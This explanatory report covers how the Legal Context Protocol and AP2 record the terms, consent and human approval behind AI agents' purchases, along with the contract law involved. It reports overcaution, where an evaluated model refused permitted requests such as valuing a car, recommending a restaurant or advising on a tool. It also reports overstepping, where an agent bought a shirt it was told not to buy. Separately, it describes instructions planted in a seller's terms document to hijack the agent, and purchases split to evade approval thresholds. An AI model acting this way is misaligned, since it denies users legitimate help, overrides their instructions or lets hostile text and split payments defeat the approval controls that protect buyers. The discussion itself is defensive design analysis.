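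In its worked example, the Legal Context Protocol concludes that a Level 3 record explicitly binds both parties. The example receipt includes the hash, the agent's signature and "the seller's confirmation", but the May draft doesn't require the seller to sign the confirmation. Without that signature, Level 3 protects the seller better than the buyer. A buyer about to sign a large contract should ask the seller for a signed receipt that includes the hash and the order number. This takes almost no effort and would settle most arguments about which version of the terms applied.

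*In Practice*, the Legal Context Protocol's own showcase, describes a hospital network's agent buying an MRI scanner from a German manufacturer for $185,000. The agent checks the hash, the head of procurement signs through the agent, and the receipt repeats the hash. But *In Practice* says the most important piece of evidence in the transaction is the manufacturer's signature on a checkout authorization that names the model and the price. The checkout process produces that signature, and LCP does not require one.

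The hash in the example identifies only the terms document, and a standard terms document doesn't mention the model or price of a particular scanner. Quicklizard makes the same point about prices that change from minute to minute, and advises sellers to keep a timestamped record of the price on offer and how they set it. Sales under the same terms share a hash, so identifying one of them also requires an order number or some other record of the individual deal.

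According to Agent Legal Context, a hash is not enough evidence without the document it was made from, so a buyer should keep the terms, the discovery file, the proposal, any signature and the receipt together.

### What a blockchain adds

An outside party can provide a record that neither the buyer nor the seller can change. The simplest such party is a timestamp authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time. A blockchain entry also records a time, without relying on a single company to confirm it.

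Such entries prove only that the hash existed when it was recorded, although The Legal Context Protocol presents them as proof of when a seller published its terms. If the weather company withdraws version 3 at noon, a buyer that kept a copy can still put that version's hash on a blockchain at one o'clock. The entry will be genuine, but it won't show that version 3 applied to any sale. An entry is much more useful when it also identifies the payment.

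*On-Chain Binding Patterns*, part of the Legal Context Protocol's May draft, compares six ways to link a payment to the hash of its terms. The criteria are whether the link is visible on a public blockchain, whether an auditor can find the hash from the payment alone, and whether the auditor can list every payment made under the same terms.

| Method | What happens | Can an auditor find the hash without help from buyer or seller? | Main drawback |
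|---|---|---|---|
| Native field | The payment itself carries the hash | Yes, if it carries the plain hash and not a code derived from it | Many payment systems have no suitable field |
| Overlay contract | The payment passes through the seller's own blockchain program, which logs the hash | Yes | The program needs a security audit, and each payment costs more |
| Sidecar attestation | The seller or a third party publishes a second record that links the hash to the finished payment | Yes, if somebody published it and the record is still available | An extra record for each payment or batch of payments |
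| Id-reuse | The payment carries a number calculated partly from the hash | No, but the auditor can test a hash it already has | The auditor also needs the other inputs |
| Opaque challenge | The buyer's payment signature covers a message that contains the hash, but the message stays off the blockchain | No | The auditor has to get the original message, usually from the seller |
| Protocol extension | The payment protocol adds official support for the hash | Usually | Agreement on a new extension can take months or years |

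The clearest example of a native field is on Tempo, a blockchain that MPP can use for payments. A transfer of one of its tokens can include a 32-byte memo, the length of a SHA-256 hash. The seller puts the hash in its proposal, and the buyer includes it in the transfer's memo, so it is recorded on the blockchain with the payment. In the refund dispute, both sides could then look up the same entry and see the amount, time and hash.

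The seller still has to check the memo before delivering anything. The buyer makes the transfer, so a dishonest buyer could insert the hash of version 3 when the proposal quoted version 4. If the seller ships the data anyway, it has created a public record that favors the buyer.

Integra Ledger's software writes a separate blockchain record for each sale, containing the parties and a reference to the terms. To avoid delaying the purchase, it calculates the record's number immediately and prints it on the receipt, then creates the record in the background. According to the Legal Context Protocol, Integra's system guarantees that the record will eventually exist. A buyer that depends on the record should look it up a little later, because the receipt is issued before the record exists.

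Most small purchases don't need a blockchain record. A receipt signed by the seller costs almost nothing and settles the usual dispute over which version of the terms the agent accepted. A blockchain makes more sense if the parties don't trust each other to manage their keys or records, or if an outside auditor has to check many sales without either side's help.

### What the agent made of the terms

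Even with a signed receipt and a blockchain entry, the hash doesn't show whether the agent read the terms. A program can download a file, calculate its hash and pay without passing any of the text to the AI model. According to the Legal Context Protocol's legal appendix, the record "substitutes structural certainty for psychological inquiry". It shows what the seller offered and what the buyer accepted, but not what the agent understood. A buyer that wants more evidence can have the agent log which clauses it found and which of the principal's rules it applied to them.

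The hash also does not detect harmful content. Someone can write a terms document that includes instructions aimed at the agent. If the agent passes the whole document to its language model, the model may follow those instructions as though they came from the principal. The hash will still match, because the agent has received exactly what the seller published.

Security engineers have no reliable way to prevent this. *Security and Privacy Considerations*, part of the documentation for Google's payment protocol AP2, assumes that preventing such attacks is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The Legal Context Protocol recommends that the agent base its decision on structured data, such as the amount and the jurisdiction and dispute method in the discovery file, rather than directly on the prose of the terms.

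That advice is good but limited, because the discovery file has no field for the refund period, automatic renewal or limits on liability. An agent that needs to check those has to read the text of the terms. At Level 1 the file may contain only the address of the terms, and in the project's own worked example the agent takes even the jurisdiction from the document.

The hash covers only the terms document, so it doesn't protect the structured fields, even though the project describes them as coming from a verified, integrity-protected channel. The weather company could change the jurisdiction in its discovery file from Illinois to New York without changing `atrHash`. An agent should check that the field matches the clause in the terms, and halt if it doesn't.

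A safer design uses the language model only to extract specific values from the prose, such as a refund period of 14 days. An ordinary program then compares those values with the principal's rules. A manipulated model could still output 30 days when the document gives 14, but it could not approve the purchase by itself or raise the spending limit.

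## Deciding which purchases wait for a person

In the May 2026 draft (v1.4) of the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), the buyer policy sets which purchases wait for a person. The principal writes the policy's rules, and the buyer's own software applies them. LCP has no server between buyer and seller that could hold up a payment, and nothing in a seller's discovery file can make an agent wait for a person. Published accounts disagree about whether LCP stops purchases. PYMNTS reports that it "halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off," while the American Arbitration Association (AAA) denies that LCP is a checkpoint or blocks deals.

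The Legal Context Protocol's page on buyer policies is advisory apart from one requirement. Buyers can write their rules in any form, or have none, but the policy engine (the program that applies the rules) MUST be able to halt a transaction before signing. Read literally, this covers only Level 3, because at Levels 1 and 2 the agent accepts by paying and signs nothing. The vacation booking in the PYMNTS report would probably happen at Level 1 or 2, where an engine that controls only the signing key couldn't stop it, so a sensible engine also controls the payment.

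The launch doesn't seem to have changed this. The only stop in Four Pillars' account of the launched specification is when the hash of the terms doesn't match. Neither that account nor the AAA's launch-day article mentions a buyer policy or a pause for a person, so PYMNTS is probably describing what a buyer can set up around LCP. If someone installs an agent that supports LCP but writes no policy, the agent won't pause for a person.

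The AAA's denial is accurate about the protocol but slightly misleading about the deals. By the AAA's own account, the agent proceeds only "if satisfied", so an agent that isn't satisfied blocks the deal.

### What goes into a buyer policy

The project has included this idea from the start. The glossary of the March 2026 draft, Agent Legal Context, defined a "Terms Policy" that sets the legal limits of an agent's authority. The May draft lists eight kinds of rule. The agent has to look in different places for the facts it needs to apply them, and some are harder to find than others.

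| Rule | Example | Where the agent finds the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum level | Level 2 for subscriptions | The fields present in the discovery file |
| Accepted jurisdictions | United States, EU, United Kingdom | `disputeResolution`, or the text of the terms if the seller left that field out |
| Accepted dispute methods | The rules of the AAA or of JAMS, another private dispute provider | `disputeResolution`, or the text of the terms |
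| Required dispute clause | Needed for any large contract | `disputeResolution` |
| Commitment caps | $5,000 a month, or a term of at most a year | The proposal for the price, usually the terms for the duration |
| Approval threshold | A person decides above $10,000 | The proposal |
| Seller's identity | A verified business registration | Usually an outside identity service, because the discovery file has no field for it |
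| Readable formats | Markdown, plain text or JSON | `termsFormat`, or the server's format label |

The engine applies these rules after the agent has downloaded and checked the terms, and before it uses any signing key. The engine then permits the purchase, rejects it, or escalates it by holding it for review. The suggested reasons to escalate are an amount above the cap, a jurisdiction or dispute body the buyer hasn't dealt with before, a first purchase from a seller, and anything else the agent finds unusual.

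The draft is inconsistent about unfamiliar jurisdictions. One passage has the engine reject any jurisdiction outside the accepted set, while another has it escalate a new one. A buyer can resolve this by keeping separate lists of accepted and refused jurisdictions and sending everything else to a person. The program also has to match "New York, USA" to "USA" and Germany to "EU", because sellers fill in the field as free text.

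The draft lets either a person or a "supervisor agent" with greater authority approve an escalated purchase, so one AI program could hold a purchase and another could release it. The Legal Context Protocol's Level 3 page recommends human review above a set amount. A principal who wants a person to decide should write that into the policy.

Most buyers will keep their policies private, though the draft lets them show sellers a few rules, such as the minimum level and accepted jurisdictions, to filter out unacceptable offers early. The approval threshold should stay private, because a seller that knows an agent can sign alone below $10,000 has a good reason to charge $9,900.

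### A $25,000 commitment

The Legal Context Protocol's worked example shows what happens when a purchase exceeds the threshold. A company's agent wants to commit it to spending at least $25,000 a year on an online data service. The company's policy includes these lines:

```yaml
minimum_level: 3
sign_only_below_usd: 10000.00
require_human_approval_above_usd: 10000.00
```

1. The agent downloads the discovery file and finds `acceptanceRequired: true`, so it knows that the seller won't deal without a signature.
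2. It downloads the terms and checks their hash.
3. The policy engine compares $25,000 with $10,000 and escalates. The signing key stays out of use.
4. A person at the company reads the terms, the proposed commitment and the dispute clauses, and approves.
5. The agent signs the hash, the details of the deal and the time with its own key, and sends the signature to the seller.
6. The seller checks and records the signature, then confirms the deal and issues a receipt. The agent keeps the terms, the signature and the receipt.

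The policy's two limits leave a small gap at exactly $10,000. The agent may sign alone only below that amount, and the policy requires a person only above it. Requiring a person for amounts "at or above" $10,000 would fix this.

The draft lets the buyer choose how the agent asks a person for approval, such as by email, phone notification or a screen in a purchasing system. It doesn't set a deadline for the answer, so the buyer should. A request still unanswered by then should count as a refusal. Otherwise, if the person is away, the agent may hold an offer long after it has expired.

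The seller could also change its price or terms while the person is reading. After the person approves, the agent should check that the proposal's hash and amount still match what the person saw, and ask again if either has changed.

The buyer also has to decide which amount to compare with the threshold, since a commitment of $25,000 a year costs $75,000 over three years. The same appendix lets the agent enroll in monthly plans of up to $5,000 without any approval rule. A plan at $4,900 a month costs $58,800 a year, more than twice the annual commitment that waits for a person. Skipping approval makes sense if the company can cancel the plan each month, but the spending cap applies whether or not it can.

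### Purchases that pass an amount limit

An agent could make three commitments of about $8,333 instead of one of $25,000. Each is below $10,000, so the engine permits all three if it checks each one separately. Checking a running total catches the second commitment, because it takes the total above $10,000.

| Commitment | Amount | Checked alone | Running total | Checked against the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
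| First | $8,333 | Passes | $8,333 | Passes |
| Second | $8,333 | Passes | $16,666 | Waits for a person |
| Third | $8,334 | Passes | $25,000 | Waits for a person |

This can happen without anyone cheating. The seller might offer its service in four-month blocks, or the agent might find that small orders go through faster.

The total needs to cover a set period. If the policy used calendar quarters, the agent could commit $9,900 on March 31 and another $9,900 on April 1. A rolling window of 90 days prevents this, although the agent can still commit almost $10,000 every three months, or about $40,000 a year. A company with many agents also needs one shared total. If two agents check it at the same moment, each purchase may fit under the limit on its own even though the two together exceed it, so the engine should reserve the amount of each purchase before either agent pays.

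An agent can also spread its spending across several sellers. According to Dakota's documentation on agent spending limits, each payee may have its own budget, so adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee. In a response published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, King Yew C recommends a cap on each transaction, a cap on total spending over a period, and a threshold for human approval.

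The vacation buyer can lose money even when the agent stays within budget. The agent finds a fare for $1,400, a hotel for $1,100 and a car for $350. The total of $2,850 is within the $3,000 budget, and there is no splitting to detect. But every part is non-refundable, so the buyer loses the full $2,850 if the dates turn out to be wrong. A lower budget wouldn't help much, because the buyer is happy to spend that amount on a trip that can still be changed.

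Some small purchases should wait for a person because the price is absurd. Mastercard's May 2026 report *The race for intent, consent & control* describes a viral video in which someone manipulates a shopping agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. A $10,000 threshold wouldn't catch that purchase, but a comparison with the usual price of bread would.

A more useful policy might contain rules like these:

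```yaml
ask_a_person_if_any:
  - commitment_usd >= 10000           # over the full term
  - total_90_days_usd >= 10000        # same seller or same project
  - new_seller and price_usd >= 250
  - renews_automatically and not approved_before
  - non_refundable_usd >= 500         # all parts of one task
  - price_usd >= 2 * usual_price_usd
  - value_missing and price_usd >= 50
```

The names and amounts are examples. The second rule covers the split contract, and the fifth covers the trip. The renewal rule applies at any price because the total cost of a $30 subscription has no limit if nobody remembers to cancel it. The rule for new sellers includes a minimum price because otherwise a person would have to approve the first one-cent call to every new data service.

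Refunds and renewals are difficult because the discovery file can list the address of a returns service but doesn't show whether a fare is refundable or a plan renews automatically. A language model has to find that in the terms, and it may miss a clause or misread it. The last rule applies when the model finds nothing. If the terms of a $1,400 fare don't mention refunds, the agent should ask instead of assuming the buyer can get the money back.

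For a trip with several parts, the agent should ask the person once, before it buys the first non-refundable part. If it buys a non-refundable flight and then asks about the hotel, the person can no longer refuse the trip without losing the fare.

### The cost of asking too often

Each of these rules takes up somebody's time. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 purchases a month, and a person needs five minutes to review one properly. If the policy escalates 2% of purchases, the reviewer spends a little over three hours a month on 40 requests. If a broad rule for new sellers raises the share to 15%, the reviewer spends 25 hours on 300 requests. Someone with other work to do will soon start approving them unread. That can be worse than having no approval step, because the company then has a record of a person agreeing to something without considering it.

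Surveys suggest that many consumers would tolerate a fair number of approval requests, at least at first. PYMNTS reports that 23% of US consumers trust AI to handle payments. Mastercard cites an Accenture survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, in which only 9% were open to an agent that buys independently within limits they set. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap between their figures doesn't mean much. The right number of requests is still largely guesswork because both surveys measured attitudes toward delegation, not how carefully people read requests after receiving dozens in a day.

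Mastercard concedes that approval at checkout clearly signals consent, but objects that it limits what agents can do. It expects people to set the conditions in advance and review only the exceptions. Mastercard sells payment infrastructure for agents, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. But it is probably right about repeated, cheap purchases, because nobody will supervise thousands of one-cent calls.

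A separate question is whether agents ask a person at the right times. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), which Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned, tested a language model on 47 written scenarios, 40 for consumers and seven for businesses. The model received a contract describing its duties and a file listing what it was allowed to do, including a $200 limit per transaction, approved vendors and a ban on automatically renewing subscriptions. It answered one request per scenario in text and made no real purchases. Seven programmed checks tested for specific behavior, such as disclosing a commission, and a second language model judged whether the whole answer matched the expected one.

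The model passed the check for offering a chance to confirm or correct a purchase in all 47 scenarios, but this check is easy to pass. An answer can pass because it contains a phrase such as "Would you like me to proceed?", and answers also pass when there is nothing to buy. The language-model judge passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. In all seven failures, the model refused something it should have done. For example, it said valuations were outside its authority when asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, and it declined to recommend a restaurant because its approved vendors were Apple and Amazon.

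A model can also apply a buyer policy too broadly. In one case, a user asked which project management tool to sign up for, and the model declined because it couldn't buy subscriptions that renew automatically. The limit on purchases was reasonable, but the user only wanted a recommendation. An ordinary program that checks only proposed purchases can't block a request for advice.

Greenwood used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the failure rate is a poor guide to current agents. The scenarios also don't test whether an agent can tell when to ask for confirmation. In one of them, a user tells the agent to buy AirPods from Amazon for $179. The price is within the spending limit and Amazon is on the vendor list, but the expected answer still includes a request for confirmation. Greenwood bases this on a US statute on electronic contracts that sometimes lets a person undo a mistaken purchase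 if the system gave them no chance to correct the mistake. But an agent that asked about every purchase would pass this check and be useless to a company that wants 98% of its purchases to go through unattended.

A better test would mix purchases that need a person with purchases that don't, and count how many of each are handled wrongly. A company can run this test on its own records. It can check which rules triggered requests for review and how long the reviewer spent on them, and have a second person recheck a sample. If reviewers approve nearly every request under one rule, the limit may be too low, or they may have stopped reading the requests. The second person's check helps show which is happening.

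### What an AP2 mandate records

A buyer policy works only if the agent can't pay without going through the engine. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer sees a valid access token, which the person may have approved weeks earlier, and completes the sale. The retailer can't see the instruction not to buy, which stays with the company that provides the agent.

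Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches the user's limits to the purchase so that other companies can check them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the payment companies, including the one that supplies the user's card or account details.

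If the user is present, the seller signs the final cart and the agent passes it to a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. The user sees the cart there and approves both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the signed cart, so the approval is valid only for that cart.

If the user will be away, they approve "open" mandates in advance. AP2 gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent repeats the task as it understands it, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. The open mandates contain the user's limits and the agent's public key, and should expire as soon as the task allows. Once the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and sends them with the open ones. The seller and the payment companies then check the purchase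 against the limits, again using ordinary code.

A buyer policy controls only the buyer's own software, so an attacker who takes over that software may be able to switch the policy off. Limits that several outside companies check are harder to get past. AP2 also lets a seller that isn't sure what the user wants pause the purchase until the user comes back and confirms. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* extension adds mandates to Google's shopping protocol. Once both sides support the extension, the seller must refuse a checkout without a mandate, so the protocol itself blocks the deal, which LCP doesn't do.

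The limits available in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include an amount range, a total budget, allowed payees and conditions for repeated use. None concerns refunds, so the $2,850 trip would pass. The Legal Context Protocol's *AP2* page proposes adding legal limits to the user's advance approval, such as acceptable jurisdictions, required dispute methods and a maximum contract length. (The page still uses an older name, "Intent Mandate", for that approval.) AP2 allows new kinds of limit if somebody defines the data and how to check it. A refund limit would also require sellers to state their refund terms in a form a program can read.

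Total budgets are harder to enforce than they look, because someone has to track earlier purchases. FARIGATE, a product that verifies mandates, records budget and recurrence limits but doesn't yet enforce them, according to its documentation. AP2 tells agents not to use the same open mandate for overlapping purchases, but its security guidance says payment companies "MAY" reject such purchases, so they don't have to. If the mandate permits repeated use and nobody tracks the total, the three $8,333 commitments get through here too.

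When the two protocols are used together, the AP2 mandate records what the user allowed, and LCP records which terms came with the purchase. Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its records.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, would generally require agents with documented authority from a user to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that authority. Luitel objects that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence that links different companies' records, which the buyer of the unwanted shirt needs.

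### Proof that a person approved

In the $25,000 example, only the agent signs on the buyer's side. The draft's list of evidence contains the terms, the discovery file, the agent's signature, the seller's receipt, the buyer policy and the address of the dispute service. It has no separate entry for the person's approval, and the policy shows only that someone was supposed to approve the deal.

The policy is weak evidence on its own, because the buyer keeps it and could edit it later. A company that expects to rely on its policy should save a dated copy of each version and record each copy's hash somewhere the company doesn't control.

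The simplest remedy is already in the draft, which lets the person sign directly when the policy escalates. For a consumer purchase, a checkout mandate that the user approved on a trusted surface does much the same job. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a more elaborate record for payments and other actions that are hard to undo. For the $25,000 contract, a simplified version might contain:

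```json
{
  "action": "sign annual contract",
  "seller": "weather.example",
  "order": "2026-1187",
  "commitment": "25000 USD per year",
  "atrHash": "0x5be2...91c4",
  "policyHash": "0x71aa...0c2d",
  "reason": "magnitude",
  "approver": "head-of-procurement",
  "expiresAt": "2026-12-01T12:15:00Z",
  "signature": "0xe40b...19d6"
}
```

The person signs with a key that neither the agent nor the approval service holds, so neither can forge the approval. Changing the price or the terms invalidates the approval. The hash of the policy identifies the version that was in force. In Schrock's design, the program that requested an action can't approve it, and a company can require several people to sign. The approval also works only once if the system carrying out the action keeps a list of used approvals.

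The `reason` field records why the agent asked for approval. Schrock allows six reasons: the action is irreversible, the amount is too large, the agent is uncertain, the situation is new, the agent lacks the authority, or a policy rule requires approval and none of the other reasons fits. The non-refundable trip would count as irreversible, and a first purchase from a seller as new. The person signs this field too, so the record shows the reason the agent gave, which may not be the real one.

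Schrock acknowledges that such a receipt shows only that a registered key signed a specific action. Someone else has to establish which person holds the key, and the receipt can't show that this person understood the contract. The software must generate the on-screen summary from the exact action that the person is signing. A company can also demand evidence of what the software displayed, though this wouldn't prove that anyone read the summary.

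Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, focuses on what happens while the agent waits for a decision. The agent's session is paused, and the request goes to one or more named people in a fixed order until one of them decides. This handles unanswered requests better than LCP's draft does, because there is another person to ask. Sato also wants a record of the person's reasons, which is more informative than a click on "approve".

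Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and neither is an adopted standard. A company can already have the approver sign the hash, the amount and the order number, and type in one important term, such as the last day to cancel. Finding that date takes about a minute and is hard to do without opening the contract.

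## What the record proves in law

A court hearing a dispute over an AI agent's purchase may have to decide whether the parties made a contract, which terms it contains, whether the agent had authority to accept them, and whether the law will enforce them. The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) mainly provides evidence of the terms and helps less with the other questions.

| Question | What an LCP record can show | What it leaves out |
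|---|---|---|
| Was there a contract? | That an agent paid or signed | Whether the buyer had fair notice of the terms |
| Which terms? | The exact text, if the payment or a signed receipt carries the hash | Other terms that may apply, and anything the agents negotiated separately |
| Did the agent have authority? | Which key signed, at Level 3 | What the principal told the agent, and what the seller knew about it |
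| Will the law enforce the terms? | The wording that a court has to examine | Consumer-protection rules and the circumstances of the sale |

### Contracts that no person reviewed

In the United States, a contract doesn't fail merely because software made it. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* counts 49 states that have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). New York, the exception, has its own statute on electronic records. Under section 14 of UETA, enacted in West Virginia as *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". According to the drafters' official comment, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machines.

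Section 14 also leaves the terms of the contract to other applicable law. UETA removes the objection that no person was involved, but the seller must still show under ordinary contract law that its terms became part of the deal.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made through electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This condition matters because a buyer whose agent disobeyed will argue that the agent's action was not attributable to the buyer. Hoffman nevertheless treats the two statutes as equivalent.

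The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for cross-border trade in July 2024. Article 5 of the published text (UNCITRAL, 2025) prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person cannot avoid attribution solely because the result was unexpected.

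A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it, so the American Arbitration Association (AAA) is premature in presenting the UNCITRAL model law as carrying UETA's principle into cross-border practice. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the UNCITRAL model law and other recent UNCITRAL texts.

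James Toomey, who teaches contracts at Iowa, argues that language models can't agree to anything. As Hoffman summarizes the argument, when one model offers widgets and another accepts, neither means anything by it, so courts have no reason to enforce the result. Hoffman largely agrees when the models aren't acting for anyone. But a real purchase has people on both sides, and a supplier that has already shipped the widgets has relied on the deal.

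### Does going ahead count as consent?

US courts generally ask whether the buyer had reasonable notice of the terms and then did something that showed agreement. These are some of the leading decisions on websites:

| Decision | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Specht v. Netscape* (2002) | People clicked a button to download free software. The link to the license was further down the page, out of sight. | No agreement, because a reasonable user wouldn't have known about the license |
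| *Register.com v. Verio* (2004) | Verio's software robot queried a database every day. Each answer came with terms that restricted the use of the data for marketing. | Agreement, because Verio knew the terms and kept taking the data |
| *Feldman v. Google* (2007) | An advertiser had to click to accept a scrolling box of terms before using an advertising service. | Agreement, including to the choice of a California court |
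| *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014) | A customer ordered two tablets from a site with a link to its terms on every page, near the checkout buttons. | No agreement, because a nearby link was not enough without further notice or an act of assent |
| *Meyer v. Uber* (2017) | A customer registered on a screen that stated, below the button, that creating an account meant agreeing to the linked terms. | Agreement, because the notice was clear and the customer went ahead |

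Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1* states that "Proceeding constitutes consent" and cites UETA, E-SIGN and eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic signatures. Legal Context Protocol's *Examples* calls the result "affirmative consent". But the project's legal appendix describes the extension of browsewrap to agents as unsettled.

The appendix is right that the two US statutes stop a court from rejecting a contract just because it is electronic, and that eIDAS does much the same for signatures. But none of these laws makes silence or payment count as agreement to a document. Whether either counts depends on notice, and *Nguyen* shows that an easily found link may not provide enough.

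The answer may well depend on whether the agent opened the terms. Suppose an agent that doesn't support LCP buys a plan from the weather company. It never looks for the discovery file, which no human customer would see either. Publishing a file at a standard address doesn't give notice to software that isn't built to check there, so the company is in a worse position than Barnes & Noble, whose link was at least on the page.

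A purchase in which the agent downloads the terms before paying is much closer to *Verio*. The buyer can hardly complain that the seller hid a document the buyer's own software fetched. But people at Verio knew the terms themselves, and the company's robot came back every day, so a court might hesitate to treat one download by a consumer's agent as notice to the consumer.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered sales that trading software had made on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price. The exchange, Quoine, argued that the deals rested on a mistake the other side knew about. The court looked for that knowledge in the person who had programmed the software, because the program followed fixed rules and knew nothing itself. If a court took the same approach to notice, a file in an agent's memory wouldn't settle what its principal knew. A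 language model is less predictable than that trading program, so the programmer's knowledge may be a poor guide too.

A seller that wants to rely on consent at Level 1 should keep its server logs, because LCP creates no other evidence that the agent opened the terms. At Level 2, a payment that carries the hash is better evidence that the agent at least received the hash.

### What a signature adds

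A Level 3 signature is a much clearer act of acceptance, but under UETA its effect still depends on the circumstances. Even if nobody stole the key, a buyer can argue that its agent signed without authority. The Legal Context Protocol nonetheless concludes in its worked example that a buyer who has signed cannot later deny consent.

The Legal Context Protocol's legal appendix attributes "presumptive legal effect" to a signature that meets the standard for an advanced signature under the EU's eIDAS regulation, but eIDAS makes only the stricter "qualified" type equivalent to a handwritten signature. It also defines a signatory as a natural person, which includes a head of procurement but not an agent with its own key. A company can instead use an electronic seal, which eIDAS created for organizations.

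The EU's Consumer Rights Directive also requires traders to make sure that consumers explicitly acknowledge that they must pay. If a trader doesn't do this, the order doesn't bind the consumer. Websites usually meet the requirement with a clearly labeled order button. An agent that orders through a programming interface never sees a button, and it is unclear whether its payment or signature would count as the acknowledgment. A European seller would be safer having the consumer confirm the order.

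### When there is more than one set of terms

A hash identifies one document, but a purchase may involve several. A traveler who books through a travel site may face the airline's conditions, the site's terms and the agent provider's terms. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out in *Contracting by Agent* that these terms may conflict and that the customer may have seen none of them. An LCP record from the airline doesn't show whether the travel site's terms also apply or which terms prevail.

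Negotiation makes this harder. McCormack and Hoffman's April 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, includes a dispute in which two agents negotiate changes to published terms. As Hoffman describes it, the parties end up with the published terms, the negotiated changes, both agents' logs and the platform's settings, and nobody knows which is the final agreement. LCP helps if the seller writes the negotiated version into a custom document and sends its hash. But if the agents agree on a change by message and the seller still sends the hash of its standard terms, the record points to the wrong text.

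Under UETA, where another law requires a seller to provide information in writing, the buyer must be able to keep the electronic version. If the seller prevents the buyer from storing or printing a record, the seller also can't enforce it against the buyer. LCP requires a downloadable file, which fits both rules well, and a temporary link should be fine as long as the agent can save the document.

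The other part concerns errors in transmission. The first rule in West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* applies when two parties have agreed to use a procedure that detects changes or errors, such as checking a hash. If only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught. Suppose the seller sends a correct hash, the terms change on their way to the buyer, and the buyer's agent skips the check. The buyer may then be unable to hold the seller to the altered text. Because the parties have to agree to the procedure first, a seller that wants this protection should put the check in its terms.

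### A refundable ticket

FBT Gibbons expects the important cases to be ordinary ones, such as an agent that books a nonrefundable fare whose terms the user never reviewed. Suppose the vacation buyer tells the agent to book a refundable ticket, but the agent misreads the fare conditions and pays $1,400 for a nonrefundable one. The airline's terms are clear, and the payment includes their hash. Two weeks later, the buyer has to cancel the trip and asks for a refund.

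Under Section 14 of UETA, the traveler can't get out of the purchase by arguing that no person reviewed it. The hash then shows that the fare was non-refundable. LCP has worked as intended, and the evidence helps the airline. The traveler needs another argument, and the natural one to try first is that the agent lacked authority to make the purchase.

#### Actual and apparent authority

Actual authority comes from what the principal told the agent. The traveler asked for a refundable ticket, so the agent had no actual authority to buy a nonrefundable one. The Legal Context Protocol's legal appendix oversimplifies by treating any signature that complies with the buyer policy as within the agent's actual authority. The traveler's policy may allow any trip under $3,000, while the instruction to buy a refundable fare appears only in a chat. A court should consider both the policy and the chat.

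Apparent authority comes from what the principal led the seller to believe. The traveler gave the agent a name, a payment card and perhaps an airline login. The airline received no information about refunds and routinely sells non-refundable fares, so its belief that the agent had authority to buy one was probably reasonable. That would be enough to bind the traveler. The result would probably change if the agent had sent the airline a message limiting the purchase to refundable fares, because the airline could no longer reasonably hold that belief.

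All this assumes that ordinary agency law applies to software, which is far from certain. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. UETA's official comment also calls an electronic agent a tool. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), courts had not yet applied agency principles to autonomous AI systems as of October 2025.

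If the agent is only a tool, its authority doesn't matter, and the traveler bought the wrong ticket with a faulty tool. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a Canadian small-claims tribunal, gives some support to this view. The airline had to pay a customer because its chatbot had told him he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, although the airline's terms ruled this out. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* reports that the airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity", but the tribunal treated it as an interactive part of the website.

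The decision only modestly supports holding a traveler to an agent's mistake. It concerned misleading information on a company's own website, and the company controlled the chatbot. The traveler, by contrast, may be using a large technology company's product and have little control over how it reads fare conditions.

#### The error rule

The second rule in the West Virginia Legislature's section looks more promising. An individual who makes an error in an automated transaction can sometimes undo its effect if the other side's software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. Greenwood calls this rule section 10(b) and treats it as a minimum that a contract can't waive, and UETA does prevent the parties from varying it.

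But the rule covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. Here the traveler's own agent made the error, and under UETA's official comment, the general law of mistake governs errors by electronic agents. The rule would fit better if the traveler had personally typed the wrong date into an airline's chatbot and the chatbot had never shown the booking for confirmation.

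Under the general law, a person who made a mistake alone can sometimes escape the contract. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) lists the conditions:

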